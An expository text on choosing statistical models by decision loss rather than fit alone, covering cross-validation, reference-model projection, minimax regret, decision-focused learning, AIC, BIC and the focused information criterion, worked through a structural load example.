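*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) uses the same measure of regret, the true value lost by trusting the surrogate's choice. Calculating it exactly requires knowing the true value of every candidate. The paper separately tracks cases where the surrogate over-predicts a candidate's true value, which it calls "false optimism". This error deserves special attention because a search for the highest-rated candidate tends to pick one that the surrogate overrates.

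Engineers can reduce the regret without improving the surrogate everywhere. Chandrashekar and Krishnamurty (2002), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Engineering Models*, fit a first surrogate to a few simulations and use it to find the promising designs. A design is promising if no other design is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. They then run the full simulation at a selection of these designs and update the surrogate with the results. Their case study is a windshield wiper arm. They note that a highly detailed model is wasteful early in design, while a coarse one causes serious errors at the end. The appropriate level of accuracy therefore changes during a project.

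### Can the analyst pick the cost to get a simple model?

A critic can object that analysts who want a simple model will find a loss function that justifies one. Kadane and Dickey are open to this objection. They argue that good economists use simple models and that positive rewards for simplicity seem to be required to explain this, but someone could justify any habit in the same way.

Sebastiani and Ramoni (1998), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations of Graphical Model Selection*, give an example of how strongly the losses can affect the choice of model. Two variables may each influence a third, so there are four candidate models: neither has an influence, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. Choosing a model that is too simple incurs a loss of h for each influence it misses. Choosing one that is needlessly complex, or that includes the wrong influence, incurs a loss proportional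 to k.

If the first three models each have probability 0.2, the last has 0.4, and the two variables have two and three categories, Sebastiani and Ramoni's formulas make the simplest model best when h is below 1.67k and the fullest model best when h is above it. The objection is correct for losses like these, because the data do not determine h or k and neither has a unit that would let an outsider check it.

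Saving effort is a weaker reason to use one model when the costs can be expressed in money. Suppose that the expected cost of 198.0 for the Gumbel design in the load example corresponds to 2 million dollars for a bridge pier. Using the mixture instead saves more than 45,000 dollars and takes an afternoon of calculation. An engineer who chose the Gumbel to save effort would have to value that afternoon at 45,000 dollars or more. For a garden wall costing 2,000 dollars, the saving is under 50 dollars, so using one model is sensible. Weighing the saving against the effort gives different answers for the two structures, whereas a fixed preference for simple models would give the same answer for both.

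The effort a model requires also changes over time, so a penalty for that effort may stop being reasonable. Inverting a matrix for a regression with 20 variables took noticeable effort in 1976 and now takes a fraction of a second, so the computation is no longer a reason to drop a variable. The time needed for a detailed simulation of a structure can still be a good reason to use a simpler simulation.

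Faden and Rausser admitted that analysts usually have only crude estimates of these costs, and they didn't specify a complexity cost function for their own examples. But their results show that if the cost depends only on the number of variables, the best model of any given size is always the one that fits best. A biased estimate of the cost can therefore change how many variables the analyst chooses, but not which model is best for that number.

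The extra difficulty of explaining a mixture is hard to price, and it is probably the cost an analyst could most easily exaggerate. To justify using a single model, that cost would have to exceed what the mixture saves. If the client for the pier wants the Gumbel alone because it is easier to understand, that choice costs more than 45,000 dollars, and a small part of that money would pay for somebody to explain the mixture.

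## Choosing when every candidate is false

In the load example the states of the world are the two candidate models, so the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the expected loss seem to be degrees of belief that the normal and the Gumbel, respectively, are true. But an engineer knows that both are false. Under the normal, the load has a probability of about three in ten million of being negative, which is impossible, and no two-parameter formula describes traffic, wind and snow exactly. If each weight were the probability that its model is true, both weights would be zero, every design would have an expected loss of zero, and the method could not choose between them.

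The argument fails at its first step because expected loss needs probabilities for the states of the world, and the candidate models do not have to be those states. Vehtari and Ojanen take the state to be a future observation, which here is the largest load on the planned structure. The engineer needs a distribution for that load and can use it to judge a design without believing that any candidate is true. On this reading, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 only help to build the distribution. Mixing the two models in those proportions gives a probability of 0.0038 that the load exceeds 165.1, and the engineer can ask whether that figure is believable.

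### Three positions on the truth

The engineer still needs a distribution over which to take the expected loss. In their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), Bernardo and Smith distinguished three positions, writing M for the set of candidate models. Vehtari and Ojanen use these positions to sort methods by the distribution over which each takes its expectation.

| Position | What the engineer believes | Where the expectation comes from |
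|---|---|---|
| M-closed | One of the candidates is the true model, but it is not known which | The mixture of the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities |
| M-completed | A fuller model, which is not one of the candidates, expresses the available knowledge best | The predictions of the fuller model |
| M-open | No model that anyone could now write down would describe future data well | The observations themselves, which stand in for future ones |

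Taken literally, the M-closed position suits few problems outside computer simulations in which one of the candidates generated the data. Vehtari and Ojanen nevertheless think it is often reasonable to proceed as if it held, because mixtures of models have predicted well in practice. In 1984 San Martini and Spezzaferri proposed a criterion of this kind, which rates each candidate by its expected log score under the mixture of all the candidates. For the load, the normal's expected log score exceeds the Gumbel's by 0.6 × 0.187 − 0.4 × 0.091 = 0.076 per observation, so the criterion selects the normal. The position supplies only the distribution, and the engineer must still choose the loss. With the same mixture and an overload cost of 10,000, the engineer should use the Gumbel.

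The M-completed position needs no probabilities for the candidates. Suppose the engineer thinks the load is the product of many factors, and so believes it is lognormal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Under that belief, the design based on the normal model has an expected cost of 207.7, and the design based on the Gumbel model has an expected cost of 195.3. The Gumbel is therefore the better model to use, even though the engineer is sure it is false.

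The choice of position matters more as data accumulate. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a blog post, points out that when every candidate is false, the usual posterior probability of the candidate closest to the truth still tends towards 1, even if that candidate is far from the truth. The log score measures this closeness, and in the load example it depends heavily on low loads. A long record could therefore make an engineer nearly certain of the candidate that is worse in the upper tail.

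### Cross-validation step by step

In the M-open position, the engineer has to estimate each candidate's expected utility from the observations alone. Fitting a model to all the data and averaging its utility over the same data gives a measure of goodness of fit, which makes every model look better than it is. Cross-validation avoids this by testing each model on observations that played no part in fitting it. The most thorough version leaves out one observation at a time:

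1. Set aside one observation, yᵢ.
2. Fit the candidate to the other n − 1 observations and find the best act under the fitted model.
3. Record the utility of that act when yᵢ occurs.
4. Put yᵢ back and repeat the steps for every other observation.
5. Average the n utilities.

The result estimates the expected utility of using the candidate:

(1/n) Σ u(aᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the observations i,

where aᵢ is the act chosen without yᵢ. For example, take three recorded loads of 90, 100 and 110, and a model that predicts every load by the average of the records. The average is 100, and the squared errors are 100, 0 and 100, with a mean of 67. Without the 90, the prediction is 105 and the squared error is 225. Without the 100 the error is 0, and without the 110 it is again 225. Cross-validation therefore gives 150, more than twice the first figure. If the loads have a true variance of 100, the expected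 squared error of an average of three records is 133, so 150 is slightly pessimistic. Each test uses a prediction based on two records instead of three, and this bias shrinks as the sample grows.

The procedure requires fitting each model n times. Analysts often divide the data into ten parts and leave out one part at a time, which requires only ten fits per model. Information criteria such as AIC approximate the result without refitting. To compare two models, Vehtari and Ojanen take the difference between the models' utilities at each observation. The average of these differences estimates the advantage of one model over the other, and their standard deviation divided by √n estimates the standard error of that average. If the advantage is small compared with its standard error, *Comments on Limitations* recommends averaging the models instead of selecting one.

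### Why cross-validation is weakest for rare, costly events

Suppose the engineer has 50 recorded lifetime maxima and uses cross-validation to compare the two load models with an overload cost of 10,000. The models' parameters are fixed, so leaving out an observation does not change the designs. If none of the 50 loads exceeds 165.1, the estimated cost is 165.1 for the normal and 191.8 for the Gumbel, and the engineer picks the normal. When the Gumbel is true, this happens in 65% of such records. If a single load falls between 165.1 and 191.8, the estimate for the normal rises by 10,000/50 = 200 to 365.1. The true expected cost of the normal design is 251.1, which the estimate can never equal.

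The estimated standard error can be small even when the comparison is unreliable. In a record without overloads, it is zero, because the design based on the normal costs exactly 26.7 less at every observation. If the Gumbel is true, the engineer would need about 1,460 lifetimes to reduce the real standard error to half of the difference in cost. Vehtari and Ojanen note that a limited sample represents only some of the possible future values, so with thick tails the estimate can depend strongly on which rare observations the sample contains. They add that the choice of utility can make this worse. A threshold cost is a bad case because almost the whole difference between the designs comes from loads that few records contain.

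*Comments on Limitations* gives the example of a rare disease that a survey of hundreds of people may miss entirely. Using the survey as a stand-in for the future would put the disease's prevalence at zero, so the post recommends adding prior information about what the data lack. It calls the large uncertainty of cross-validation "the price we pay for not trusting any model". Engineers who design for rare overloads usually cannot accept that much uncertainty and need to trust some model of the tail.

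### Reference models and projection

An engineer who is willing to trust a model of the tail takes the M-completed position. That model becomes the reference model, the richest description that the engineer believes after checking it against the data. Each candidate's utility is then averaged over the reference model's predictions. The estimate does not jump when one more overload appears, because the reference model already gives some probability to every load, but it is only as good as the reference model. The oracle that Silionis and Anyfantis built for the corroding steel specimen was a reference model.

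Projection uses the reference model to fit the candidates as well as to judge them. For each of many draws of parameter values from the reference model's posterior distribution, the analyst finds the parameter values of the simpler model that bring its predictions closest to the reference model's. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log score lost by predicting with the simpler model if the reference model is true. The average divergence over the draws is the candidate's discrepancy, δ. Dupuis and Robert proposed in 2003 to keep the simplest model whose relative explanatory power, 1 − δ/δ₀, is high enough, where δ₀ is the discrepancy of a model with no variables. If δ₀ is 0.50 and a model with four variables has a δ of 0.02, its explanatory power is 96%.

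The simpler model needs no prior of its own, which avoids the trouble with vague priors. It can also include information that could not be obtained by fitting it directly to the data. In a regression, a model that keeps only one of two related variables can include part of the other's effect.

Projection still depends on the loss. Suppose the reference model for the load is a mixture of 0.6 normal and 0.4 Gumbel. The normal with the smallest divergence from the mixture has the same mean and standard deviation, 100 and 20, so it is the original candidate and leads to a capacity of 165.1. Widening the normal to minimize the expected cost instead gives a standard deviation of about 24.5, which leads to the best capacity under the mixture, 178.3.

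### How selection favours lucky models

Estimates of utility contain random errors, and a model can rank first because its error was favourable. If two equally good models have independent errors of the same size, the higher estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. With 100 such models, the highest is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high. An error that is the same for every model doesn't affect the choice, because it leaves their order unchanged. A slightly biased estimate with little noise can therefore be better for selecting a model than an unbiased one with a lot of noise.

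In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, Piironen and Vehtari (2015) compared ten methods of selecting variables in simulated regressions with 100 variables, only 15 of which affected the outcome. The variables came in groups of five, with correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within a group, and noise made up 30% of the outcome's variance. For each setting, they generated 50 data sets of 100, 200 or 400 observations and scored the selected models on 1,000 new observations. Their reference model was an average over many combinations of variables. The methods based on estimated utility added one variable at a time, always the one that improved the estimate most, so a full search compared 5,050 models.

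With 100 observations, ten-fold cross-validation and five other methods that reuse the data selected models that predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse. During the search, the cross-validated score rose well above the score on new data. The two scores agreed on average for the models with no variables and with all 100 variables, which involve no selection. Cross-validation performed reasonably well only with 400 observations, and even then it overestimated how well the selected models would predict.

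Projection did much better. With 100 observations, it came very close to the reference model's predictions using about 10 to 15 variables on average, and its results varied much less between data sets. Ranking variables by their posterior probability was slightly better at identifying the variables that mattered, but it produced models that predicted worse.

The simulation favoured the reference model because the data came from a linear model with normal errors, exactly the form the reference model assumed. Five real data sets provide a fairer test. They included crime rates in 1,992 communities and two cancer data sets with more than 1,500 variables but only 54 and 62 observations. Projection was again the most reliable method, although for ovarian cancer a model with the five or so most probable variables predicted better. A rule of 95% explanatory power kept too few variables in two of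 the data sets and more than necessary in two others. Piironen and Vehtari therefore recommend repeating the whole search with part of the data left out each time (cross-validation) and using the results to decide how many variables to keep.

These experiments compare thousands of candidates by log score rather than by the loss from a decision. Selecting between two candidates is much less risky. The projected model also inherits any mistake in the reference model, and Piironen and Vehtari admit that there is no automatic way to construct a good one.

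### Acting as if the model were true

Economists face the same problem when they advise governments. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes a common practice he calls as-if optimization, which means specifying a model, estimating its parameters, and taking the action that would be best if the estimates were exactly right. Its users usually defend it by proving that the estimates approach the truth as the sample grows. Manski objects that these proofs assume the model is correct, and that they apply to unlimited data, while the decision has to be based on a limited sample.

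Manski's alternative comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. The analyst lists every state of the world that seems possible, usually including many outside the model. A procedure is a rule that turns any data set into an action. For each state, the analyst calculates the procedure's average loss over the samples that the state could produce and subtracts the loss of the best action for that state. The difference is the procedure's regret in that state, and the analyst prefers the procedure with the smallest maximum regret. Manski thinks this criterion is useful when nobody can state a believable prior.

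He illustrates the point with missing data, a problem he studied with Dominitz. Suppose that an engineer wants to predict the share of a reservoir's spare capacity that the next flood will fill, a number between 0 and 1. The engineer has records of 100 floods, but one flood in five went unrecorded because the gauge failed. A standard model assumes that the unrecorded floods resemble the recorded ones, and predicts the average of the records. A more cautious procedure counts each missing flood as 0.5. With squared-error loss, their maximum regrets are:

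| Procedure | If the missing floods resemble the recorded ones | If the missing floods could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the records | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Count each missing flood as 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0116 |

The average of the records is four times better than the cautious procedure if we judge them only by states that agree with the standard model. But a gauge may well fail because a flood is large, and once the list of states includes that possibility, the cautious procedure is more than three times better.

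In the load example, the maximum regret is 43.8 for the normal and 21.0 for the Gumbel, so the engineer should use the Gumbel. This calculation needs no probabilities. Because both candidates are false, the comparison should also include other distributions. The table adds two more with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| True distribution of the load | Regret from using the normal | Regret from using the Gumbel |
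|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 21.0 |
| Gumbel | 43.8 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 16.9 | 4.5 |
| Fréchet type, shape parameter 0.1 | 60.2 | 2.4 |

The maximum regret from using the normal rises to 60.2, while the Gumbel's stays at 21.0. An engineer who can choose any capacity can reduce the maximum regret further. If only the normal and the Gumbel are possible, the capacity with the smallest maximum regret is almost exactly the mixture design of 178.3, but only because the weights happen to be 0.6 and 0.4.

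Minimizing maximum regret and minimizing expected loss can favor different ways of using data. Suppose the engineer will see one recorded lifetime maximum before choosing. The rule that picks the better-fitting model is wrong 46% of the time if the normal is true and 40% of the time if the Gumbel is, so its expected regrets are 9.7 and 17.5. The rule that minimizes expected loss from equal priors nearly always picks the Gumbel, and its expected regrets are about 20 and 0.3. The fitting rule therefore has the lower maximum regret (17.5 against about 20) but the higher average regret with equal weights (13.6 against 10.2).

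When there are two designs and each is best in one of two states, the criterion always makes the same choice as expected loss with equal probabilities, so it ignores any good reason for thinking one state more likely. It is also sensitive to the list of states. If the engineer adds a Gumbel distribution with a standard deviation of 40, the regrets in that state are about 545 and 190, and that state alone determines each design's maximum regret, however improbable it is. Expected loss would give an improbable state a small weight.

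The statistician Herman Chernoff also objected in 1954 that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a supplier offers a third structure with an expected cost of 145 if the normal is true and 300 if the Gumbel is. It has the largest maximum regret, 92.6. But its low cost if the normal is true raises the Gumbel design's regret in that state to 46.8, so the normal design now has the smallest maximum, 43.8. Manski replies that decisions should be judged by their effect on welfare, and that when one action alone minimizes maximum regret, no other action is at least as good in every state and better in some. That defence is sound, but an engineer would struggle to explain to a client why a rejected offer changed the design.

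### Fitting a model to the decision

Engineers can change how they fit a false model instead of how they judge it. Likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, while decision-loss fitting chooses those whose recommended action would have had the lowest average loss on the data. A third method uses no model and takes the action with the lowest average loss on the data. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) lists routing, inventory control, pricing and healthcare among the fields where people usually fit a predictive model and then optimize.

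*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method with the lowest regret in large samples depends on how large the model's error is compared with the random error from limited data.

| Error of the model compared with random error | Likelihood fitting | Decision-loss fitting | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
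| About equal | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | Highest regret | Middle | Lowest regret |

Likelihood fitting uses the information in every observation, so its estimates vary least from sample to sample. But if the model is wrong, those estimates lead toward the wrong action. Lan and colleagues tested this by simulating a shop that orders several products, where each unsold unit costs 5 and each unit of unmet demand costs 1. The results matched the table, and decision-loss fitting had the lowest regret when sampling error and model error were about equal. They also show that a false model does little harm if it differs from the truth in a way that resembles a change in one of its parameters, because likelihood fitting then absorbs almost all of the difference.

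Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) explain the same pattern in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* by splitting the regret into three parts. The first remains however much data there is, and is never larger under decision-loss fitting than under likelihood fitting. The second shrinks like 1/√n and is zero for decision-loss fitting. The third shrinks like 1/n and tends to be smaller for likelihood fitting when the model is nearly right. Decision-loss fitting is therefore better when the model is clearly wrong and there is plenty of data, but likelihood fitting can be better when the model is nearly correct, particularly at avoiding very large regrets.

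The power company that loses 99 times as much on a shortage as on an excess needs the capacity that demand stays below with 99% probability. If demand follows the Gumbel but the company fits a normal, likelihood fitting gives a capacity of 146.5 instead of 162.7, and more data will not correct the error. Decision-loss fitting approaches 162.7 by widening the normal. If demand is actually normal, 1,000 records give the capacity estimate a standard error of about 1.2 under likelihood fitting and 2.4 under decision-loss fitting. Decision-loss fitting then has nearly four times the expected regret. Because the normal has two parameters and the company makes only one decision, decision-loss fitting here amounts to estimating the capacity directly from the data.

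Another approach is to allow for prediction errors when choosing the action. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a method that also takes this caution into account when fitting the prediction model. All the methods tested assumed a linear relationship. As the true relationship moved further from linear, this method's decision losses rose less sharply than those of the others, even though it predicted less accurately than a rival that made equally cautious decisions but ignored the caution when fitting its model. In the smaller problems where the true relationship was linear, these two methods performed about equally.

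For rare overloads, however, decision-loss fitting has the same weakness as cross-validation. With 50 recorded maxima, every overload adds 200 to the average cost, so the capacity with the lowest average cost is almost always just enough to hold the largest recorded load. The chance that the next load exceeds the largest of 50 earlier ones is 1 in 51, whatever the distribution. If the Gumbel is true, the expected cost of this design is about 357, of which 196 comes from overloads. The design chosen with the false normal model, given the correct mean and standard deviation, has an expected cost of 251.1. An engineer with a short record therefore does better with a wrong model of the tail than with no model, and better still with a model chosen to account for the cost of an overload.

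## What information criteria assume about loss

An engineer who fits several models with standard software seldom states a loss. The software reports an information criterion, such as AIC or BIC, for each model, and the engineer chooses the model with the lowest value. Each criterion either estimates an expected loss or ranks models as an expected loss would, so choosing by a criterion also means adopting its loss.

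### From Kullback–Leibler divergence to AIC

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, starts from a measure of how far a candidate distribution g is from the true distribution f. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(f, g) = ∫ f(y) log(f(y)/g(y)) dy.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of g from f equals the average log score of f minus the average log score of g when the observations come from f. It is zero if f and g are the same and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution is true. In the load example, it is 0.187 for the Gumbel when the normal is true and 0.091 for the normal when the Gumbel is true.

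The average log score of f is the same for every candidate. The candidate with the smallest divergence is therefore the one with the highest expected log score on new data, and the analyst can look for it without knowing f. The obvious estimate of that score is the log-likelihood of the fitted model, which adds up its log scores on the data in hand. This estimate is too high. Suppose that a model has k parameters, that θ̂ holds their maximum likelihood estimates from n observations, and that θ* holds the values with the smallest divergence from the truth. In large samples:

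1. On the n observations used for fitting, θ̂ scores higher than θ* by k/2 on average, because the analyst chose it to score well there.
2. On n new observations, θ̂ scores lower than θ* by k/2 on average, because it contains estimation error.

The fitted log-likelihood therefore exceeds the expected score on new data by k, an excess that statisticians call optimism. Subtracting it gives log p(y|θ̂) − k. Hirotugu Akaike, who published the result in 1973, multiplied this by −2:

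AIC = −2 log p(y|θ̂) + 2k.

The three recorded loads of 90, 100 and 110 from the cross-validation example can serve as a check. Suppose the standard deviation is known to be 10, so that the mean is the only parameter. The squared deviations from the average of 100 add up to 200, which is also their expected total for three such loads. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is −200/(2 × 100) = −1. On three new loads, the expected squared error is about 133 per load, or 400 in total, so the expected log-likelihood is −2, apart from the same constant. The optimism is the difference of 1, which equals the number of parameters.

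*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) gives the conditions for this correction. It holds for large samples, or for a normal linear model with a known variance and a flat prior. The derivation also assumes that the errors are independent once the parameters are fixed. Informative priors reduce overfitting, so subtracting k overcorrects. In mixture models, several parameter values can describe the same distribution, so the large-sample theory fails. Even when all the conditions hold, the correction is right only on average and may be wrong for a particular data set.

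Two later criteria relax some of these conditions. DIC (the deviance information criterion) uses the posterior mean of the parameters instead of the maximum likelihood estimate. It replaces k with an effective number of parameters, which is twice the gap between the log-likelihood at the posterior mean and the average log-likelihood over the posterior. For example, a mean that must be positive counts as about half a parameter if the measurement is near zero, because the constraint supplies half the information. The effective number can be negative when the posterior mean is far from the most probable value. WAIC (the Watanabe–Akaike criterion) scores each observation by its density averaged over the whole posterior, then subtracts the variance of the log density across the posterior, summed over the observations. WAIC also works for mixtures, and Gelman and colleagues prefer it to the other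 two, but it requires data that split into separate points, which is awkward for time series and maps. All three criteria use the log score, so changing from AIC to WAIC improves the estimate of the expected loss without changing the loss.

### BIC and the most probable model

BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, starts from the posterior probability of a model. This is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood averaged over the parameters. With many observations, the likelihood is a narrow peak around θ̂, and in each of the k directions the peak's width shrinks like 1/√n. The average is then roughly the height of the peak times n^(−k/2) times a factor that does not change with n. Taking logarithms, dropping that factor and multiplying by −2 gives the formula that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

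BIC = −2 log p(y|θ̂) + k log n.

If the candidates have equal prior probabilities, the model with the lowest BIC is approximately the most probable one. Choosing it therefore approximately minimizes expected zero-one loss, which treats every wrong choice as equally bad.

The dropped factor contains the prior for the parameters, but the prior still matters. For the 25 lifetime maxima that averaged 107.84, the Bayes factor in favour of an unchanged mean of 100 was 1.5 or 14.7, depending on the width of the prior. The BIC approximation gives √25 × exp(−1.96²/2) = 0.73, and the exact calculation gives 0.80 if the prior standard deviation is 20, the same as for a single load. An analyst who uses BIC therefore gets roughly the answer for that prior, whether or not it reflects anyone's beliefs about the mean.

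AIC and BIC can select different models from the same fitted likelihoods. Each extra parameter adds 2 to AIC and log n to BIC, and log n exceeds 2 from eight observations upwards. If a sample average lies 1.96 standard errors from 100, estimating the mean instead of fixing it at 100 reduces −2 log p by 3.84. AIC then selects the model with the estimated mean at any sample size, but BIC does so only up to 46 observations.

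AIC and BIC can disagree because they have different aims. *Prediction of cancer survival for cohorts of patients most recently diagnosed*, a medical paper that uses both, describes AIC as an estimate of a model's distance from the one that generated the data, and BIC as a criterion meant to find the true model as the sample grows, provided that model is among the candidates. Gelman and colleagues add that a complicated model can predict well and have a low AIC but a poor BIC. Kadane and Lazar (2004), in *Methods and criteria for model selection*, reviewed the many proposals for selecting models from the viewpoint of Bayesian decision theory, which treats such differences in aim as differences in loss.

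### AIC and BIC in the load example

The normal and the Gumbel have the same number of parameters, so the penalties cancel and both criteria reduce to the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1.5 in favour of the normal gives it a lead of 2 log 1.5 = 0.81, regardless of how much an overload costs.

Expected loss leads to the same kind of comparison with a different threshold. With equal priors, the engineer should use the normal if the likelihood ratio exceeds R, where R is the regret from wrongly using the normal divided by the regret from wrongly using the Gumbel. On the scale of the criteria, the normal must score better than the Gumbel by more than 2 log R.

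| Cost of an overload | Lead that the normal needs | Model with the lower expected loss | Extra expected loss from following AIC or BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.07 | Normal | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.78 | Normal | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.47 | Gumbel | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 3.88 | Gumbel | 98 |

The criteria are a good guide for the temporary platform, where the two regrets are nearly equal, but a poor one for a structure whose failure costs 100,000.

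The calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as known. If the engineer estimates them from the records, AIC penalizes each model for two parameters and the penalties still cancel, but a two-parameter penalty is too small for a false model. In large samples the optimism of a fitted normal is 1 + (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of the data are. The optimism is 2, as expected, for normal data, which have a kurtosis of 3, and 3.2 for Gumbel data, which have a kurtosis of 5.4. AIC doubles this difference of 1.2, so if the loads follow a Gumbel, AIC is biased toward the normal by 2.4 on average, about three times the lead of 0.81.

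### The case for a built-in loss

Statisticians who use these criteria know that models serve different purposes. Gelman and colleagues, like Vehtari and Ojanen, prefer a measure of accuracy that suits the application. The lecture notes for *AMS 207*, a Bayesian modelling course at UC Santa Cruz, argue that asking whether one model is better than another makes no sense until somebody says what the model is for. They also call the decision-theoretic approach "hard work".

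The first advantage of a built-in loss is that it avoids that work. Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, promote a rival method but grant that AIC and BIC need only the maximized log-likelihood, which the software has already calculated. The log score also puts models with quite different parameters on one scale, because they can predict the same measurements. Because the loss is fixed, two analysts with the same data and models get the same AIC, and neither can change the loss afterwards to make a preferred model win.

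The third advantage concerns unknown users, for whom the log score is the usual choice. It is the only score, up to a change of scale, that is both proper and local. A small divergence also protects every user to some extent. If a user's loss can vary with the load by at most B, the regret from acting on g when f is true is at most

2B √(KL(f, g)/2),

by an inequality due to Mark Pinsker. In the load example, B is 10,000 and the divergence of the normal from a true Gumbel is 0.091, so the regret cannot exceed about 4,270. It is actually 43.8. The guarantee holds for any purpose, but it is too loose to help an engineer who faces rare and expensive failures.

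These advantages matter to a hydrological service that publishes flood distributions for a whole country, but much less to the designer of one pier, who knows how the distribution will be used and could estimate, at least roughly, the cost of failure.

### The focused information criterion

Claeskens and Hjort proposed in 2003 that the user should name one quantity, the focus, and choose the model that estimates it best. The focus could be the mean load, the load that a structure stays below with 99% probability, or the chance that the load exceeds 165.1. If μ̂ is model j's estimate of the focus μ, its mean squared error is

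squared bias + variance,

where the bias is the average error of μ̂ and the variance describes its scatter from sample to sample. The focused information criterion, FIC, estimates this sum for each candidate, and the lowest value wins.

The variance is usually the easier part to estimate. To estimate the bias, the analyst compares the candidate with a wide model, one flexible enough to be treated as correct. Suppose that a wide model puts the 99% load at 163 with a variance of 144, and that a simpler one puts it at 153 with a variance of 64. The squared gap is 100, but part of the gap is noise. If the simpler model is a special case of the wide one and the analyst fits both by maximum likelihood, the gap has a variance of about 144 − 64 = 80. The estimated squared bias is therefore 100 − 80 = 20. The simpler model scores 20 + 64 = 84, against 144 for the wide one, so it is the better choice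 for this focus. A gap of more than about 12.6 in either direction would reverse the order. As *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data* (2026) explains, a model that is not fully correct can still give the more accurate estimate if its bias is small enough. Here the size of the true bias would have to be below √80, or about 8.9.

The ranking can change with the focus. Suppose the load follows the Gumbel and an engineer fits both candidates to 25 recorded maxima. For the mean load, the root-mean-square error is about 4.0 under either model. For the 99% load, it is about 12.6 under the Gumbel and 20.4 under the normal, which has a bias of −16.2.

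Claeskens and Hjort illustrate this with 691 people with type 1 diabetes, 134 of whom had serious damage to the retina. Five optional variables gave 32 possible regressions. AIC selected the model with pulse rate and protein in the urine for every purpose. FIC selected a model for each of four kinds of patient, all men with a high pulse rate and body-mass index. For patients with neither swelling of the retina nor protein in the urine, it selected the model with body-mass index alone, which estimated the risk at 13%. Estimates from the 32 models ranged from 10% to 20% for these patients. For patients with swelling but no protein, FIC selected a model with a measure of long-term blood sugar. For the other two kinds, FIC and AIC selected the same model. When the focus was the average over 25 actual patients with swelling but no protein, the choice between FIC and AIC hardly mattered, because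 AIC's model came second with an estimated error of 0.0859, against 0.0858 for the best model.

If the user gives weights to several foci, FIC becomes a weighted average over them. In a linear regression with normal errors and a large sample, AIC makes the same choice as this average when the foci are the equally weighted mean responses of all the cases in the data. A user of AIC thus treats an error about any case in the sample as equally important.

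When only one extra parameter is in question, FIC agrees with AIC in large samples, whatever quantity is being estimated. An engineer deciding whether to add a shape parameter to the Gumbel would get the same answer for the mean load as for the 99% load. This happens because squared error ignores the direction of the bias. If underestimates were worse than overestimates, the choice would depend on which load was being estimated.

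The theory behind these results assumes that the extra parameters lie close to the simple model's values, at a distance proportional to 1/√n. Otherwise, with enough data, the variance would become negligible and nearly all the error would come from bias. Raftery and Zheng, who discussed the original papers, doubted that this assumption was realistic. Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Rejoinder to the discussants*, replied that nobody believes a parameter changes when the sample grows from 100 to 101. The assumption keeps squared bias and variance at the same size, so that the formulas approximate the real trade-off at a given n. They also responded to critics who wanted selection to find every nonzero coefficient. If a coefficient is 0.01, estimating it may add more variance than it removes in squared bias.

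Hjort and Claeskens describe a decision that depended on a single number. In 500-metre speed skating, competitors finish in either the inner or the outer lane. An analysis of world championships needed seven parameters per championship, but the delegates from 37 nations meeting in 1994 cared only about the average difference between the lanes, which was 0.06 seconds. The Olympic rules changed as a result, and at the 1998 Games in Nagano athletes had to skate the distance twice.

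For rare loads, the weakness of FIC is its reliance on the wide model. Claeskens and Hjort also apply FIC to the birthweights of 480 girls born in Oslo, comparing a normal distribution, a heavier-tailed t distribution and the raw sample quantiles, which need no model. The normal had a sizeable bias and the t was best, but they compared only quantiles from 5% to 95%. On average, fewer than one of 480 records lies above the 99.9% quantile, so the data can hardly reveal a bias there. The engineer would have to trust a wide model of the tail, as in the reference-model approach.

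### Predictive selection for a quantity of interest

FIC fixes the quantity but leaves out the probabilities of the candidates. Terejanu, Oliver and Simmons (2011), in *Application of Predictive Model Selection to Coupled Models*, keep these probabilities and apply the log score to the quantity of interest. They had in mind quantities that nobody can measure in advance, such as the failure of a spacecraft's heat shield during re-entry. With two candidates, their rule is to use model 1 if

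risk ratio × Bayes factor × prior odds > 1.

The numerator of the risk ratio is the average loss in log score from predicting the quantity with model 2 when model 1 is true, beyond the loss due to uncertainty about model 1's parameters. The denominator is the same loss with the models exchanged. These losses are regrets, so this is the rule the engineer applied to the normal and the Gumbel, with log scores in place of money.

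If the quantity of interest is the load itself, the risk ratio for the normal is 0.187/0.091 = 2.05. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 1.5 gives 3.1, so the rule selects the normal. If the quantity is instead whether the load exceeds 165.1, which has probability 0.0006 under the normal and 0.0086 under the Gumbel, the two regrets are 0.0065 and 0.0154. The product is 0.64, so the rule selects the Gumbel. Using the regrets from an overload cost of 10,000 gives (21.0/43.8) × 1.5 = 0.72, which also selects the Gumbel. This agreement is partly luck, because the log score does not include the cost of an overload. With log-score regrets for the exceedance, the rule would still select the Gumbel if an overload cost 2,000, although the normal has the lower expected loss at that cost.

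Terejanu and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated mass on a spring, with a damper and an outside force. The quantity of interest was the mass's highest speed. They combined three models of the spring with three of the force, each fitted to its own measurements, and one of the nine combinations was the true system.

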